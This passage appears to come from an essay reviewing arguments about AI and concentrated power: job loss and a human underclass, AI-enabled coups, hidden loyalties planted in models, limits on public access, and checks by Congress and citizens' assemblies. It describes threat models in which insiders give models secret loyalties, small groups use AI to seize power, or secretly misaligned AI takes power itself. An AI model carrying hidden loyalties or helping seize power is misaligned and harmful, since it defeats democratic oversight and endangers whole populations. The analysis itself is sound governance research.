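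One objection draws on Barak's view that a permanent underclass could not last as long as people keep the vote. He thinks suffering voters would force the government to act, and rapid growth would help pay for a larger safety net. Pensioners offer some support for this view, since many democracies treat them well even though they no longer work. But pensioners still depend on officials, judges and soldiers who respect election results. If AI did those jobs too, the vote might protect people less than it does now.

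*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that AI systems able to outbid people for land, energy and materials would leave those who lose their jobs with less to live on, even if they kept trading with one another. A group of people might keep some power over AI by controlling a resource it needs. Everyone else's welfare would then depend on how that group treated them, so the few would have to be generous as well as competent.

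*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism seems fair, because chip factories and power grids depend on stable societies. A country where most people had lost their income might be too unstable to keep building better AI, though an interruption of that kind would also be bad.

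The first two steps of the argument are ordinary economics. Nobody can yet test the later steps, because no economy has run with so little human labour. If they are even partly right, preventing the outcome would require decisions about taxes, ownership and political rights. An AI company could support such decisions, but governments and voters would have to make them.

### How a small group could seize power

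Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster, deliberate version of the same danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who wanted to seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. AI could make most of those helpers unnecessary.

A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to one person. Someone inside an AI company might give a model a hidden loyalty before governments and armies adopt it. A small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems might use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into opponents' computers.

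AI companies could also become harder to restrain from within. A company that did nearly all its work with AI would have few employees who could resign in protest or threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Barak has the same worry about governments, because AIs working as officials would not resign or leak the order if told to go after political opponents.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers and governments adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and train models to follow them even when a chief executive or president orders otherwise. Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and strict security would stop insiders from adding them. Several independent groups would have access to the best systems, so that none could gain a decisive advantage over the others.

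Barak puts less trust in the models. A system on a secret military network may not have enough information to recognise that it is helping with a coup, and armed forces will want systems that refuse as little as possible. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for a company to design an AI that leaks secrets on its own judgement. He would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens capable AI of their own. An AI monitor could read huge numbers of government documents, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards, so officials could safely show it more than they would show a person.

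People who worry mainly about misalignment also have a reason to care about coups. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seized power with AI would have to rely on AI systems and could not easily use people to control them. If those systems were secretly misaligned, they could take power themselves.

### Barak's case against restricting AI to a "chosen few"

The most obvious way for a competent few to prevent misuse is to keep the best systems to themselves. Barak warns that the world would be highly unequal if only the "chosen few" had access to those systems. He accepts narrow restrictions against specific, measurable risks but opposes broad ones based on hypothetical dangers.

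He gives an example of how restriction could go wrong. People lose jobs and blame AI, and then terrorists use an AI system in a serious but limited attack. The American government panics and stops the public release of new models. From then on, only the laboratories and the security services use the best systems. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other's progress, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

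Barak also argues that if developers trust a system enough to use it for national security or to train its successor, they should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This is a good argument against reckless secret use but a weaker one for wide release, because a model with a billion users will have many who want to misuse it, whereas a model used only inside a laboratory may have none. Barak accepts that the threats differ, but replies that failures are more likely to go unnoticed when they happen in secret. He works for a company that sells access to its models, although he writes in a personal capacity.

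### What experts have no authority to decide

Even a few people who never abused their power would have to make decisions that they could not settle with their expertise. Suppose researchers agreed that building a certain system carried a 2% chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing most cancers ten years sooner. They would know more about that risk than anyone else, but a retired teacher with cancer and a parent of young children might still disagree about whether to take it. The researchers' expertise in AI would not help them decide whose preference should count. Critics of Asilomar objected to its closed process for a similar reason.

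The personal essay *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* applies this objection to AI companies, which train models on the preferences of people nobody elected, or on principles that their own staff wrote and can change at any time. The essay reports that Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, sees alignment as partly a question of legitimacy. In his view, a company has to justify its choice of values to the people affected, as well as get the model to follow them.

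Narayanan and Kapoor apply a principle from liberal political theory to laws based on predictions of an AI catastrophe. The principle is that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But it doesn't clearly favour AI companies, because the people a dangerous system might kill have not agreed to the risk either. Building the system without their consent seems at least as hard to justify as restricting it without the developer's consent.

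Barak writes that fear or dislike of AI is a rare issue that unites American voters of both parties, and that the Chinese public is far more positive. He gives no survey figures, and people who dislike AI don't necessarily support a particular policy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a halt that delays a new medicine. If Barak is right, American voters may want more caution than the people running AI companies do. Asking for their consent could then slow development, while asking the Chinese public might speed it up.

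### Whether concentration could be the lesser danger for a while

Supporters of a competent minority can reply that a short period of restricted access is safer than giving everyone a dangerous system before the defences are ready. Suppose wide access carries a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe for one year, until hospitals, DNA suppliers and others have prepared, and 0.1% a month afterwards. Restricted access carries a 0.3% monthly chance throughout, mostly because the people with access might abuse their power. With these invented numbers, the chances of catastrophe are:

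| | First year | Next nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access | 11% | 10% |
| Restricted access | 3.5% | 28% |

Restricting access for the first year and then opening it gives a 13% chance of catastrophe over the decade, compared with 20% for wide access from the start and 30% for permanent restriction. The reply is therefore reasonable if someone builds the defences during that year and the restriction then ends.

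Neither condition is easy to guarantee. Building the defences is the broad task that governments have neglected. The people who benefit from the restriction would decide when to end it, and they could always point to some remaining danger. Barak mentions that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the advantage of the countries that had tested weapons before it. He thinks the world was right to accept this for nuclear weapons, but that AI is different because it has so many peaceful uses.

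### Whether the checks need a competent society too

Law can bind a small group more firmly than voluntary promises such as the White House accord. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the executive branch should need Congress's approval to use AI in certain high-risk ways. Congress cannot foresee every choice officials will make in designing and using such systems, but relying on the officials' good faith alone would be unwise. If particular uses required approval, Congress would not have to write every rule in advance.

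Such a law would need legislators who can understand what they are approving, or staff who can explain it to them. Barak thinks Congress and the courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive, and may be unable to keep up. Auditors need similar skills and enough independence to report bad news. Judges have to enforce the rules, and officials have to obey their rulings. All this takes far more competent people than a few AI companies employ on safety, though most voters would not need to understand alignment.

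Involving everybody directly might not work well anyway. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems* draws on its author's time working at Arbitrum, a blockchain organisation whose members could vote on how to run it. Only about 10% took part, and people with many tokens could push through their own proposals. The author thinks the others stayed away because they rightly expected their votes to make little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of the opposite problem in government, where officials can follow so many procedures that they fail to do their job and lose the public's trust.

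From 2016, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people in Ireland heard evidence about the country's abortion law and recommended changing it. Two-thirds of voters then supported the change in a referendum. Because the voters made the decision, the public did not have to trust the assembly blindly. The assembly is therefore a better example of a few people helping the public decide than of a few people deciding for it, although *AI Alignment Has Two Problems* treats it as 99 people making a decision that five million accepted.

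Checks on power may also need less competence than defences do. If Congress is too divided to act, hospitals won't get the money to protect themselves. Under LawAI's proposal, the executive would have no legal right to go ahead with a dangerous use of AI unless Congress approved it, so the same deadlock would block that use. A weak legislature could therefore restrain a competent few more easily than it could protect everyone else, although it would also block some useful systems.
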